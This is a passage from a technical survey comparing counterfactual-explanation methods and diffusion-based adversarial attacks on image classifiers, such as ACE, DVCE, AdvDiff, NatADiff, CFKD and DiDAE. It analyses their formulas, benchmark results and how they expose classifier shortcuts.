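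To turn a cat into a dog, the program encodes the photograph of the cat and an arbitrary photograph of a dog, joins the two codes with a line of intermediate codes, and adjusts these until the path is as short as possible. It then lets the dog end move and minimises the path's energy, a quantity related to its length, plus λ times the classification loss, with λ rising over time. At intervals it finds the points on the path that the classifier already labels as a dog, makes the one nearest the cat the new endpoint, and adds new points between it and the cat. The endpoint gradually moves from a real dog towards the original cat. Dombrowski and colleagues' search goes the other way, starting at the cat and stopping as soon as the classifier is confident enough.

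Zaher and colleagues tested the method on animals, faces and plant leaves. The table gives their results for the animals. FID compares generated images with real ones using a network's features, and robust FID uses a robust network's features instead. Lower is better for both. The semantic margin is positive when an image lies among real images of the target class in a robust network's feature space.

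| Search | Flip rate | FID | Robust FID | Semantic margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 98% | 18.5 | 50.1 | −0.48 |
| Gradient on codes (Dombrowski and colleagues) | 92% | 23.5 | 46.7 | −0.14 |
| Riemannian, pixel metric (Pegios and colleagues) | 96% | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.03 |
| Riemannian, classifier metric (Pegios and colleagues) | 94% | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.05 |
| Robust geodesic (Zaher and colleagues) | 95% | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.74 |

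The flip rate is useless for telling these methods apart. REVISE has the highest flip rate but the worst margin. Its images are also the closest to the originals in straight-line pixel distance, at 0.73 compared with 1.14 for the robust geodesic.

The apparent size of the advantage depends on the network used to measure it. Zaher and colleagues measured distances with networks that were not used in the search. Measured with a separate robust network, the geodesic's images were 0.31 from the originals and the next best method's were 1.75. With an ordinary network, the distances were 0.53 and 0.65. Two robust networks probably have much in common, so a method that optimises the features of one will tend to do well when measured with the other. Zaher and colleagues also themselves identified particular images from the rival methods as on-manifold adversarial examples, by looking at them. The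 poor results of Dombrowski and colleagues' search with a GAN don't refute the theorem about flows.

Zaher and colleagues' explanation for their success is less convincing than their results. They say that their metric penalises brittle directions, where a tiny change can fool an ordinary classifier. But a robust network's features hardly respond to such changes, so the formula should make distances in these directions short and penalise them little. Freiesleben had the same doubt about better distance functions in general. A robust metric can still stop the search from treating two pictures as similar when they look different to people.

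Starting from a real dog may matter more than the metric. Zaher and colleagues call this start critical, because a search that begins at the cat can settle in the first region where the classifier is wrong. Their comparison with the Riemannian methods changes both the starting path and the metric, so it can't separate the two effects. Starting from a dog also doesn't remove the problem entirely. As the endpoint moves back towards the cat, only the classifier determines whether it still counts as a dog, so if some cat-like pictures are classified as dogs, the path can end at one of them.

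### Changing the classifier instead

One can also keep the same search method and explain a robust classifier instead. Zaher and colleagues cite Santurkar and colleagues (2019) and Boreiko and colleagues (2022) as showing that robust models give meaningful counterfactuals. The gradients of robust models tend to produce visible features of the target class, such as fur or a beak, where an ordinary classifier's gradients produce noise.

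The linear classifier for 3s and 7s shows why training could have this effect. If an attacker may change each pixel by up to ε, changing a pixel with weight w_k can lower the correct digit's score by up to ε|w_k|. On average, that pixel adds |w_k| times m_k to the score, where m_k is half the difference between its average brightness in 3s and in 7s. With ε = 0.25, the attacker can remove more than a background pixel with m_k = 0.02 adds, so training on worst-case images pushes its weight towards zero. A pixel on a stroke that only one of the digits has, with m_k = 0.4, still adds more than the attacker can remove. The gradient of this classifier is just its list of weights, so it starts to resemble the strokes that distinguish the digits. Deep networks are more complicated, but training on worst-case images also pushes them away from such weak features.

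*A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, by Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), relies on this difference to present an attack as an explanation. Their program, ATOS, changes pixels directly, without a generator. It minimises the classifier's loss on the target class plus a penalty on the largest change and a penalty on the number of small overlapping windows that contain any change. For a window whose squared changes add up to S, the second penalty is

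1 − exp(−S / 2σ²)

As the program lowers σ, this approaches 1 for any changed window and stays at 0 for the rest. Scattered changes touch many windows, so the program tends to concentrate them in a few regions. On an ordinary network, the result is a compact attack. Heshmati and colleagues regard the result on a robust network as a counterfactual explanation that replaces important regions of the original image with features of the target class.

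This reading is reasonable when people see the new class, but the measurements don't show that they do. The reported 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard photograph collections, is the share of images for which the classifier's answer changed. The interpretability score measures how much of the change falls on pixels that matter to the classifier, as determined from its own gradients, so noise on those pixels could score well. The two robust networks that Heshmati and colleagues used aren't fully robust either. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of small-change attacks, they get 58% and 60% of images right, so for roughly two images in five, the network is either wrong from the start or can be made wrong by a small change.

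The more serious problem is that the explanation may describe a different model from the one in use. According to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of research on robustness, features that small attacks can disturb are enough for good accuracy on ordinary images. An ordinary classifier at a bank or hospital may therefore depend on faint patterns that nobody can see. If engineers train a robust copy and explain that instead, they will get clear pictures of features that the original may hardly use. The unreadable static is in this sense a more accurate explanation of the ordinary classifier, though it doesn't help anyone understand it.

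Zaher and colleagues say that they explain standard models rather than robust ones, and their search does use a standard classifier, but a robust network determines which path the search favours. Similarly, some diffusion methods use a robust model's gradient to correct the classifier's gradient. The more strongly such a method steers the image towards a convincing dog, the less we can learn from the image about this particular classifier, because any competent classifier would call it a dog.

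An organisation can avoid the mismatch by deploying the robust classifier, but this usually means losing some accuracy, as happened with the adversarially trained MNIST network. More training data can make up for the loss, at least on simple images. Stutz and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks matched the accuracy of ordinary ones on FONTS when they had roughly one and a half to two times as many training images.

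## Diffusion models used to explain classifiers and to attack them

Two explanation methods use a diffusion model to get pictures as clear from an ordinary classifier as from a robust one. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) introduced DVCE, in which the classifier guides the denoising. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) introduced ACE, which runs a standard attack through a denoiser.

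Attackers use the same kind of generator. *AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023) and *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) start from random noise and generate pictures that people should see as one class but the classifier assigns to another. In the standard version of all four methods, the classifier's gradient pulls the image towards the target class, so the explanations and the attacks must differ in some other part of the program.

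### ACE: an attack through a denoiser

ACE starts from a photograph and a target class. Its first stage repeats four steps, 50 times in the published experiments:

1. Add a little noise to the current image. For CelebA faces, this is 5 of the 50 steps that lead to pure noise.
2. Remove the noise with a diffusion model that doesn't receive a class.
3. Run the classifier on the cleaned image, and work back through the denoising steps to find how each pixel affects the classifier's loss on the target class. Add a penalty for distance from the photograph.
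4. Change the pixels to reduce the total.

If F stands for adding noise and removing it again, the program minimises

L(f(F(x')), target) + λ · d(x', x)

This is the objective that attacks and counterfactual explanations share, with F applied before the classifier and λ weighting the distance. For step 4, Jeanneret and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD), which is common in adversarial training, without its usual limit on the size of the change.

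The filter F makes faint static useless by adding noise that hides it, then removing both with a denoiser. The noise is new each time, so a change helps only if it survives many random patterns, and visible changes are much more likely to do so.

DiffPure, an earlier defence from security research, works in the same way. It adds a moderate amount of noise to each incoming image, then removes the noise before classification. The first stage of ACE therefore attacks a classifier protected by DiffPure, and someone testing that defence could run the same program.

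The denoiser also redraws features unrelated to the class, so it may alter a person's hairstyle while the search is changing their smile. ACE's second stage compares the new image with the photograph, marks the areas that changed most, and redraws only those, keeping the original pixels elsewhere. For a smile classifier on CelebA, the flip rate barely changed, from 99.8% before this stage to 99.9% after it. A viewer can then rule out the hair as the cause, though several features may still have changed together inside the marked area.

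Some of the results are both explanations and adversarial examples. One classifier labelled traffic scenes "forward" or "slow down", and ACE changed the label by adding the colours of traffic lights to buildings. A driver wouldn't brake for a red patch on a wall, so the classifier is wrong about such a scene, but the picture shows what the classifier responds to.

Jeanneret and colleagues also tested what the counterfactuals suggested on real people. Many of the counterfactuals that turned "young" into "old" had added a frown, so they photographed someone before and after frowning, and the classifier's answer changed. Other counterfactuals suggested that the classifier associates high cheekbones and red cheeks with smiling. It did label someone with high cheekbones as smiling when they weren't, and red make-up made it more confident. They tested very few people, but the results show that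 people can use an explanation to fool a classifier without a computer.

### DVCE: guidance with help from a robust model

DVCE adds much more noise to the photograph, 100 of 200 steps, and then denoises it once. The diffusion model doesn't receive a class here either, because Augustin and colleagues wanted everything specific to the target class to come from the classifier they were explaining.

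At each denoising step, the program estimates what the finished image will look like and computes two gradients from it. One raises the classifier's confidence in the target class, and the other increases the ℓ1 distance from the photograph. The program scales both to length one and steps in the direction

0.1 × (classifier gradient) − 0.15 × (distance gradient)

where the size of the step depends on the diffusion model's own prediction. Without the scaling, a user has to choose new weights for every photograph. Augustin and colleagues tried six settings of an earlier method, Blended Diffusion, to turn a keeshond into a chow, another breed of dog. The classifier's confidence in "chow" ranged from 0.07 to 0.99.

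This works for robust classifiers, but an ordinary one still produces adversarial examples. When an ordinary Swin transformer was used to turn a picture of a ladybug into one of a weevil, the picture hardly changed, yet the network became 99% confident that it showed a weevil.

Their remedy is to bring in a second, robust classifier. Let v be the ordinary classifier's gradient and w the robust one's, both for the target class. If the angle between them is at most α, the program follows w. If it is larger, the program tilts v towards w by the angle α and follows

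u = cos α · v/‖v‖ + sin α · w⊥/‖w⊥‖

where w⊥ is the part of w at right angles to v. They call this a cone projection, because the directions within α of v form a cone.

Suppose the program has to turn a brown butterfly into a monarch and can change the image only by adding static and making the wings orange. The ordinary classifier responds only to static, so v = (1, 0), and the robust one only to orange, so w = (0, 1). With α = 30°, the projection gives the direction (0.87, 0.50). The ordinary classifier's score rises because of the static, while all of the orange comes from the robust classifier. Someone who sees the finished picture will notice the orange wings and wrongly conclude that the ordinary classifier relies on them.

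Real gradients overlap to some extent, and the denoiser removes much of the static, so the visible changes may be partly responsible for the change in the classifier's output. But the picture doesn't show how much they contribute. This is a problem by Augustin and colleagues' own standard. They criticise an earlier method for using a generator that uses class information, since this might introduce a bias, but a robust classifier trained on the same classes can introduce one too.

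One could test for it with a classifier that converts every picture to grey before classifying it, and so can't depend on colour. If DVCE still made the wings orange, the colour must have come from the robust classifier or from the diffusion model, which has learned that wings of that shape are usually orange. ACE doesn't use a second classifier, but its diffusion model could also add the colour.

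Augustin and colleagues report that their images were more realistic than those of two earlier methods, and that people in a user study found the features more meaningful. Both results are about image quality, so an image can do well on both and still show features that the ordinary classifier barely uses.

They also state that the projected direction always raises the ordinary classifier's score, but the formula they print can lower it. The formula multiplies u by its inner product with w, which is negative when the two gradients are more than 90° + α apart. Two classifiers' gradients for the same class will rarely be that far apart, but an implementation should set the step to zero when they are.

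### AdvDiff: requesting one class and steering towards another

AdvDiff starts from pure noise and uses a diffusion model that accepts a class. At every step, the model makes two estimates of the noise in the picture, one for the requested class and one for no class in particular. The program uses

(1 + w) × (estimate with the class) − w × (estimate without it)

This is classifier-free guidance. It exaggerates whatever the class adds to the estimate, so with a large w the picture becomes a more typical member of the class. The attacker requests the source class, then moves the partly denoised picture x by

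σ² · s · (gradient of log f(target | x))

where σ² is the variance of the noise at that step and s sets the strength of the attack.

The factor σ² comes from Bayes' rule. Without an attack, the next picture x' follows a bell curve around a mean m, so its probability is proportional to exp(−‖x' − m‖²/2σ²). To favour pictures that the classifier assigns to the target class, one multiplies this by f(target | x'). Near m, the logarithm of f is roughly a straight line with slope g, so the product is proportional to

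exp(−‖x' − m‖²/2σ² + (x' − m)·g)

Completing the square gives another bell curve with the same variance, centred at m + σ²g.

This is the standard derivation of guidance, except that the classifier's term uses a different class from the one the generator is asked to produce. Dai and colleagues regard it as theoretical support that earlier attacks lacked. The derivation does explain the size of the step, but it assumes that the classifier works on partly noisy images. Dai and colleagues used ordinary classifiers, so the guidance had little effect in the early steps.

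After finishing a picture, the program computes the gradient of the target class once more, adds a multiple of it to the starting noise and denoises again. It makes 10 such passes for MNIST digits and 5 for ImageNet pictures, and keeps a picture only if the classifier assigns it to the target class.

On ImageNet, 99.8% of attacks on a ResNet-50 succeeded. The generated images had an FID of 16.2 (lower is better), compared with 12.3 for the same diffusion model without an attack. An attack in the style of Song and colleagues that generated images with BigGAN, a GAN, succeeded 96.8% of the time, with an FID of 25.4.

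AdvDiff places no limit on how much it changes a picture, but the changes seem to be small. Its pictures scored 0.96 on SSIM, a measure of similarity for which 1 means identical. DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then denoises it, reduced the attack's success rate to 41.6%, so it often removed the change that fooled the classifier. Collins and colleagues generated pictures with and without this kind of guidance, and found the difference so slight that they count the results as norm-bounded adversarial examples. They suggest that the diffusion model pulls the picture towards realistic images while the classifier pulls it towards the target class, and that the easiest way to satisfy both is to produce one of the many adversarial examples very close to a realistic image.

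### NatADiff: images between two classes

Collins and colleagues want larger changes, because the ordinary photographs that classifiers get wrong often contain something associated with the wrong class. In one, a school bus drives past banks of snow, and ResNet-50 classifies the bus as a snowplow. Their method, NatADiff, is meant to generate such pictures by steering towards a mix of the true class and the wrong one.

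It does this with a second request. Their generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, takes text, so for a tiger that the classifier should call toilet paper, the requests are "tiger" and "toilet paper and tiger". Write v₁ for what the first request adds to the noise estimate and v₂ for what the second adds. The program uses

(estimate without a request) + 7.5(1 − μ) · v₁ + 7.5μ · v₂

and adds the classifier's gradient for "toilet paper". With μ = 0.2, the value in their main experiments, the weights are 6 for "tiger" and 1.5 for the mixture. The true class appears in both requests, so the generator never stops drawing a tiger altogether.

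Three other changes in NatADiff make faint static less useful for fooling the classifier. NatADiff averages the classifier's output over several altered copies of its estimate of the finished picture, since a pattern that works in one position often fails after a crop or a rotation. It brings in the classifier earlier than AdvDiff did in the experiments, when the picture's layout can still change. It also repeatedly adds noise back and denoises again during part of the process, so the generator can repair damage. Like DVCE, NatADiff applies the classifier to an estimate of the finished picture and scales the classifier's gradient to length one, so the explanation method and the attack share much of their procedure.

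An attacker can choose the wrong class at random or let the program pick the class whose name is closest in meaning to the true one. If the classifier doesn't output the chosen class, the program tries again with stronger guidance, up to five times in all.

### The four programs side by side

| | ACE | DVCE | AdvDiff | NatADiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting image | Photograph with a little noise | Photograph, half way to noise | Pure noise | Pure noise |
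| Class requested from the generator | None | None | Source class | Source class, and a mixture of source and target |
| Classifier's gradient | Towards the target | Towards the target, tilted by a robust classifier | Towards the target | Towards the target, averaged over altered copies |
| Distance term | ℓ1 or ℓ2 | ℓ1 | None | None |
| Stopping rule | 50 updates, then one redrawing | End of denoising | A fixed number of passes | First success, or five attempts |
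| Final check | None | None | Classifier must output the target | Classifier must output the target, or the program tries again |

No program checks what label a person would give the picture. The two attacks do run the classifier on the finished picture, but with the explanation methods, whoever evaluates them has to do that.

The requested class is the most promising candidate for the essential difference between these explanations and these attacks. They also differ in the starting image and the distance term, but those differences aren't essential. Dai and colleagues mention that AdvDiff can start from a photograph with noise added. DiffAttack, a diffusion attack that both attack papers use for comparison, changes an existing image and keeps the result close to it.

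### One photograph in both programs

Jeanneret and colleagues ran ACE on the classes "cheetah" and "cougar". Given a photograph that a ResNet-50 network correctly labels "cheetah", and "cougar" as the target class, ACE adds a little noise to the photograph and removes it. The network still outputs "cheetah", and the gradient shows which pixel changes would raise the score for "cougar". After 50 updates, ACE finds where the picture has changed and restores the original everywhere else.

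In their examples, the changes are mainly in the animal's face, and they were enough to change the network's answer. People might not agree with the new answer. If the coat keeps its spots, the animal has a cougar's face and a cheetah's body, and many people would still see a cheetah. Either way, an engineer can learn from the picture that this network gives a lot of weight to faces.

Suppose an attacker starts AdvDiff from the same photograph, with more noise added, and requests a cheetah. At each step, the network's gradient moves the picture towards "cougar". If this starts to remove the spots, the request for a cheetah tends to restore them, so the gradient's only lasting changes are those compatible with the picture being a cheetah. The result is probably an ordinary cheetah with small alterations that make the network output "cougar".

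NatADiff would also request "cougar and cheetah". This can add some of the cougar's features to the picture, such as a plainer coat, and the result could resemble ACE's. An engineer who saw both pictures without knowing which program made which might learn the same thing from each.

### Does the requested class decide what people see?

The best evidence that it does comes from Collins and colleagues, who generated the same pictures with μ rising from 0 to 0.5 and the random starting noise unchanged. As the mixture got more weight, some pictures began to show both objects, and in others the wrong class replaced the true one. People would agree with the classifier about those others, so the attack had become a real class change. Both requests include the true class, and they have equal weight at μ = 0.5, but the true class still sometimes disappeared from the picture.

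The success rate doesn't show whether a picture still depicts what the attacker asked for. If the attacker asked for a tiger and the program drew toilet paper, a classifier that correctly recognises toilet paper counts as fooled. Averaged over eight classifiers that the program hadn't used, the share of pictures they got "wrong" rose from 47% at μ = 0 to 66% at μ = 0.5, and FID improved too. Collins and colleagues chose μ = 0.2 partly by looking at the pictures, which seems the right approach when the scores can improve because the program drew the wrong thing.

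Requesting the source class doesn't always produce a picture of that class, though. Dai and colleagues tested two attacks that request it, AdvDiff and Song and colleagues' GAN attack. They showed 20 people 50 pictures from each and asked them to look for digits that had turned into another digit. People picked out AdvDiff's digits in 102 of 1,000 judgements and the GAN's in 425. Workers in Song and colleagues' own study rejected far fewer digits, but they were choosing a label for each picture. People told to look for changed digits may well report more of them.

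Dai and colleagues attribute the gap to how the two generators work. A GAN turns a short code into a picture in a single step, so a moderate change to the code can change what the picture shows. A diffusion model receives the requested class at every step, so it can correct a drift towards another digit before the picture is finished.

Withholding the class from the generator doesn't guarantee that people will label the image differently either. DVCE's generator received no class, and when the ordinary Swin transformer guided it, a ladybug still looked like a ladybug even though the transformer classified it as a weevil with 99% confidence. When the robust classifier was also used for guidance, DVCE produced convincing changes of class. A robust gradient supplies visible features, and without them nothing leads the generator to draw anything new.

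The hypothesis is about half right. Requesting the source class keeps the human label in place, though how strongly depends on the generator. Leaving the class out allows the label to change, and it does change if something visible in the classifier's gradient survives denoising. The amount of noise also matters. ACE adds little noise to avoid losing the original class, so its explanations for a face vary less than those of an earlier diffusion method by the same group.

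A direct test would run the same program twice on each half-noised photograph, with the same classifier and guidance, requesting the source class in one run and no class in the other. People would then label both pictures. If their labels differed from the source class much more often when no class was requested, the difference would show the effect of the request alone.

### Success, realism and transfer

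The rates at which the four methods change a classifier's answer tell us little about which is better. ACE changed the answer for 99.9% of faces with a DenseNet-121 classifier of smiles. On ImageNet, where it had to explain a ResNet-50 network, the rate depended on the classes and the distance term:

| Pair of classes | ACE with ℓ1 distance | ACE with ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel horse | 47% | 81% |
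| Cheetah and cougar | 77% | 95% |
| Egyptian cat and Persian cat | 85% | 97% |

The ℓ1 distance favours changes in a few places, which may be too little to turn a zebra into a plain brown horse. Jeanneret and colleagues point out that the network also uses the surroundings, and some of their counterfactuals for this pair added what looks like a stable. An attacker would regard a 47% success rate as poor, but a low rate isn't necessarily a fault in an explanation method, because it may show that the network classifies the image as a horse only after nearly everything about the zebra has changed.

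Realism scores are even harder to compare. ACE has an FID of 1.3 for smiles on CelebA, partly because most of each picture is an exact copy of a real photograph. When Jeanneret and colleagues compared the pictures with photographs other than the originals, FID rose to 4.0, and for the larger faces in CelebA HQ it rose from 3.2 to 20.2. AdvDiff has an FID of 16.2 in the paper that introduced it and about 49 when Collins and colleagues repeated the attack with Stable Diffusion. The repeat used a different generator and probably a different number of images, which changed the score more than most attacks do.

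Transfer is the share of pictures that also fool classifiers the attacker didn't use. Collins and colleagues made 2,000 pictures with each version of NatADiff, using the gradients of a ResNet-50 network, and tested them on eight other classifiers. The table's last column is the average over these eight.

| Images | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ViT-H | Eight other classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
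| Unaltered photographs | 5.3% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| PGD | 99.4% | 11.8% | 10.5% | 7.3% |
| AdvDiff, random target | 99.6% | 35.0% | 25.8% | 31.4% |
| AdvDiff, similar target | 99.9% | 42.5% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| NatADiff, random target | 96.9% | 60.1% | 36.8% | 51.8% |
| NatADiff, similar target | 99.3% | 68.3% | 45.3% | 64.3% |

NatADiff's images transfer between classifiers much better than those from the other methods. Collins and colleagues attribute this to the features NatADiff adds from the wrong class, which classifiers with different designs have learned to use.

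But the figures for AdvDiff look odd. The other classifiers got about 31% of its pictures wrong, when a transfer rate of around 7%, like that of PGD, would be expected if its changes are as slight. The figure was about 34% when the attack used either Inception-v3 or ViT-H instead of ResNet-50. Since the error rate hardly depends on which classifier the attacker used, it probably has little to do with the attack.

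A likelier cause is that many of Stable Diffusion's pictures are counted as misclassified even without an attack. The prompt is just the name of a class, and ImageNet has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the machine. If the generator draws the wrong one, every good classifier will seem to have been fooled. In the original experiments, Dai and colleagues used a generator that takes ImageNet's class labels, which can't be confused in this way, and AdvDiff's pictures transferred to Inception-v3 only 15% of the time and to ResNet-152 21% of the time.

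The main comparison includes error rates for real photographs but not for images Stable Diffusion generates without an attack, so we can't subtract this baseline exactly. If the baseline is near 30%, NatADiff adds roughly 20 percentage points with a random target and somewhat more than 30 with a similar target. That is still a large improvement over PGD, but about half of what the raw figures suggest.

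The mixed request also contributes less than the method's description implies. Without it (μ = 0), the other classifiers still misclassified 46.7% of the pictures, compared with 51.8% at μ = 0.2. Averaging over altered copies made a bigger difference, as the error rate without it was 42.4%. Both results fit the idea that visible changes transfer better than faint ones, whether they come from the request or from the classifier's gradient.

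High transfer can also be a sign of poor image quality. When Collins and colleagues attacked ViT-H, the largest network they tested, with random targets, the average success rate over all nine classifiers was 73.2%, the highest in their main comparison. But these pictures had visible artefacts and by far the worst FID of any NatADiff version in that comparison, and the researchers say the artefacts inflated the rate.

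With similar targets, the classifier often confuses one breed of dog with another, which Collins and colleagues admit makes the mistake seem less serious. The human label is also less reliable, because most people can't tell similar breeds apart. On Oxford Pets, a collection of cat and dog breeds, NatADiff with similar targets had a success rate of 96.8% against a ResNet-50 network. The pictures also fooled ResNet-152 37.3% of the time, compared with 19.5% for AdvDiff. People who know the breeds would have to judge whether these are attacks or pictures of a different breed.

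The claim that NatADiff's images resemble natural mistakes holds for only one of its versions. Collins and colleagues used FID to measure how far the images were from ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that classifiers get wrong. For attacks on ResNet-50, NatADiff with random targets had an FID of 77.3, compared with 92.4 for AdvDiff and 94.7 for unaltered photographs. The images made with similar targets transferred best to other classifiers, but with an FID of 95.9 they were no closer to ImageNet-A than unaltered photographs were.

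## Generated images that expose a classifier's shortcuts

When ACE painted traffic-light colours onto buildings, the classifier misclassified the pictures, but they correctly showed what it responded to. This can happen whenever a classifier relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the class in the training data but doesn't define it. Suppose nearly every cow in a training set stands on grass and nearly every camel on sand. A classifier can then classify most of the images correctly from the ground alone. If someone puts a cow on sand and the classifier outputs "camel", the picture is an adversarial example, because people still see a cow. It also explains the classifier, because only the ground changed. This fits Freiesleben's view that adversarial examples are a special case in which the classifier is wrong.

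An engineer could label such a picture "cow" and add it to the training data.

### Sorting counterfactuals for retraining

Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) turned this into a procedure in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the reactions of the people around him.) They began with toxicology, where specialists count follicles in slices of rat ovary. A primordial follicle has one ring of granulosa cells, and a growing follicle has several. An industrial partner gave them 1,600 follicles and a trained detector with high test accuracy.

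Heat maps of the pixels that supported the detector's answers didn't highlight the rings or reveal what the detector used instead. The researchers then masked everything outside each cell, trained a classifier on the masked pictures, and searched for counterfactuals with Dombrowski and colleagues' method. To turn a primordial follicle into a growing one, the search made it bigger without adding any cells, which suggests that the classifier relied on size. A heat map can't easily show this, because size isn't a property of any one pixel. These counterfactuals explain the classifier trained on masked pictures, so they are only indirect evidence about the original detector.

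Counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD, repeats four steps:

1. For each training image, choose another class and search the generator's codes until the classifier is 80% confident of it.
2. Show the original and the altered picture to a teacher, who decides whether the feature that defines the class has changed.
3. If it has, call the picture a true counterfactual and label it with the target class. If it hasn't, call it a false counterfactual and keep the original label.
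4. Add the pictures to the training data and retrain the classifier.

The search goes past the decision boundary because new examples on it would hardly move the boundary. The method also needs a generator that can produce images with the shortcut but without the class, such as an image of a large follicle with a single ring.

False counterfactuals are unrestricted adversarial examples, so training on them with the right label is a form of adversarial training. Dunn and colleagues' adaptive attack still worked after such training. Removing one shortcut may likewise leave others in place, so it makes sense for CFKD to search again after each retraining.

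The teacher can be a person who clicks one of two buttons on a web page, or an oracle classifier trained on data without the shortcut. Bender and colleagues recommend the oracle for experiments because it is inexpensive and repeatable, and they report that human feedback gave comparable results in one test. They admit that the oracle has little practical use, since anyone with its training data could train the classifier on those data instead.

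They track progress with feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals made from validation images that the teacher accepts as true. Ordinary validation accuracy can't reveal a shortcut that also works on the validation data. If the teacher rejects 150 of 200 counterfactuals because they only change the follicle's size, feedback accuracy is 25%, even if the classifier gets every validation image right.

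*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) adds both kinds of counterfactual to the training data, but versions from 2026 discard the true ones. The classifier already labels those correctly, so it probably learns little from them. A picture in which the follicle gained cells and also grew could even reinforce the shortcut.

### Editing the caption

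In *LANCE*, Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) look for shortcuts by editing test photographs, without searching for edits that change the classifier's answer. A captioning model describes a photograph, and a language model changes one part of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the medium (for example, from photograph to painting). Stable Diffusion then edits the photograph to match the new caption, with the aim of keeping everything else the same.

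They trained the language model by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on about 600 sample edits from GPT-3.5. The fine-tuned model then produced about 35,000 edits to captions of ImageNet photographs, including 14,100 that changed the background described.

Prabhu and colleagues change features that shouldn't matter to a classifier's task, such as hair colour for a smile classifier, and see whether its answer changes. A counterfactual for the same classifier might instead change the curve of the lips. In Prabhu and colleagues' main example, a ResNet-50 network correctly labels a photograph of a dog sled, but its answer is highly sensitive to the breed of the dogs.

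The test works only if a person would give the edited image the same label as the original. A filter therefore drops any edit that is too close in meaning to the name of the photograph's class. One sample edit replaces "hockey puck" with "basketball", and both are ImageNet classes. If an edit like this got past the filter, a classifier that correctly answered "basketball" would be marked wrong.

Another check uses CLIP, a network that represents pictures and captions in the same space, to test whether the picture changed in the same direction as its caption. The paper defines the score as one minus the cosine of the angle between the two changes, so a perfect match scores 0. But its algorithm keeps pictures that score above a threshold, which would keep the worst edits. Presumably either the definition or the algorithm contains a misprint.

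A range of ImageNet classifiers were less accurate on the edited pictures, and the drop was larger and more consistent than with the baseline methods. LANCE doesn't run the classifier while building the test set, so it also keeps the pictures that the classifier gets right, and the drop therefore estimates how often such edits cause mistakes. CFKD's search shows that a mistake is possible, but not how common it would be among ordinary edits. But LANCE can easily miss a shortcut that captions don't usually mention, such as the size of a follicle.

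An edit may also alter parts of the photograph that the caption doesn't mention. To attribute a mistake to the breed of the dogs, a researcher would have to run the photograph through the same editing program with its caption unchanged and check that the classifier still outputs "dog sled".

### Changing one feature of a foundation model

CFKD needs many counterfactuals, and a gradient method such as ACE takes over half a minute to make each one. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) replaces the gradient search with a single calculation. Its method, DiDAE, edits the features of a foundation model, a large network that is trained on broad data and can serve as a base for other classifiers. For photographs of faces, the foundation model was CLIP.

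Let z be the list of numbers that the foundation model computes from a photograph. A dictionary is a set of directions v₁, v₂ and so on in the space of such lists, each ideally corresponding to one concept, such as hair colour. To change concept k, the program computes

z' = z + δ · vₖ

and passes z' to a diffusion model trained to draw pictures from such lists. The diffusion model also receives a noise pattern recovered from the original photograph, which preserves details such as the pose and layout.

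The full version of the method appeared in October in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) report that it made about 48 counterfactuals per second on simple synthetic pictures and 14 on faces, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for the slowest gradient methods.

To explain a particular classifier, the program approximates its score by a linear function, P(z) = w·z + b. Moving along vₖ then reaches the decision boundary at

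δ = −P(z) / (w·vₖ)

In the earlier worked example, with w = (3, 4) and a score of −5, DeepFool changed the two features by 0.6 and 0.8. To reach the boundary by changing only one feature, the first would have to change by 5/3, or about 1.67, or the second by 5/4, or 1.25. Suppose the first feature is hair colour, the second is gender, and the classifier is supposed to detect blond hair. DeepFool changes both, so a viewer can't tell which one mattered, whereas DiDAE makes a separate picture for each.

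DiDAE moves a feature to the most extreme value found in the validation data. If the hair-colour feature can rise by only 1.2 and the gender feature by 1.3, only the gender change will reach the decision boundary. The resulting picture is a false counterfactual that exposes the classifier's use of gender.

The October version can also search a dictionary of thousands of directions for those a classifier uses. Many edits that cross the boundary in the calculation have no effect once the program draws them, so the program runs the real classifier on each finished picture. It then encodes the picture again to check that the intended feature changed in the right direction.

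To test this, Bender, Kunz and colleagues planted a shortcut by filtering the training photographs so that a jet of water helped to predict "fireboat" rather than "lifeboat". According to the calculation, editing the water jet would change the classifier's answer in 444 cases. It did so in 109 finished pictures, and 92 of those passed the final check. For another direction, automatically named "hertfordshire", the count fell from 309 to 4. Passing the final check doesn't rule out other changes in the picture.

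They also found a previously unreported shortcut. A classifier of freight and passenger cars responds to a view down the rail tracks, and it labels some pictures of empty track "freight car". Neither of its two classes is correct for empty track, but an engineer can still learn about the shortcut from such a picture.

The table shows how retraining on false counterfactuals affected accuracy. Each value is an average over the combinations of class and shortcut, so a classifier that used only the shortcut would score about 50% on a two-class task.

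| Task | Shortcut | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 91.9% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 74.3% | 78.3% |
| Presence of the number 128 | Presence of the number 713 | 74% | 87% |
| Crocodile or lizard | Background | 57% | 64% |
| Freight or passenger car | Rail tracks | 96.4% | 97.2% |
| Fireboat or lifeboat | Mainly the water jet | 95.5% | 98.1% |

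The first two rows are from Bender and Morik, and the rest are from the October paper. On the square task, background brightness matched the class in 98% of training images. The best of four other repair methods, which use labels for the shortcut, reached 78.6%.

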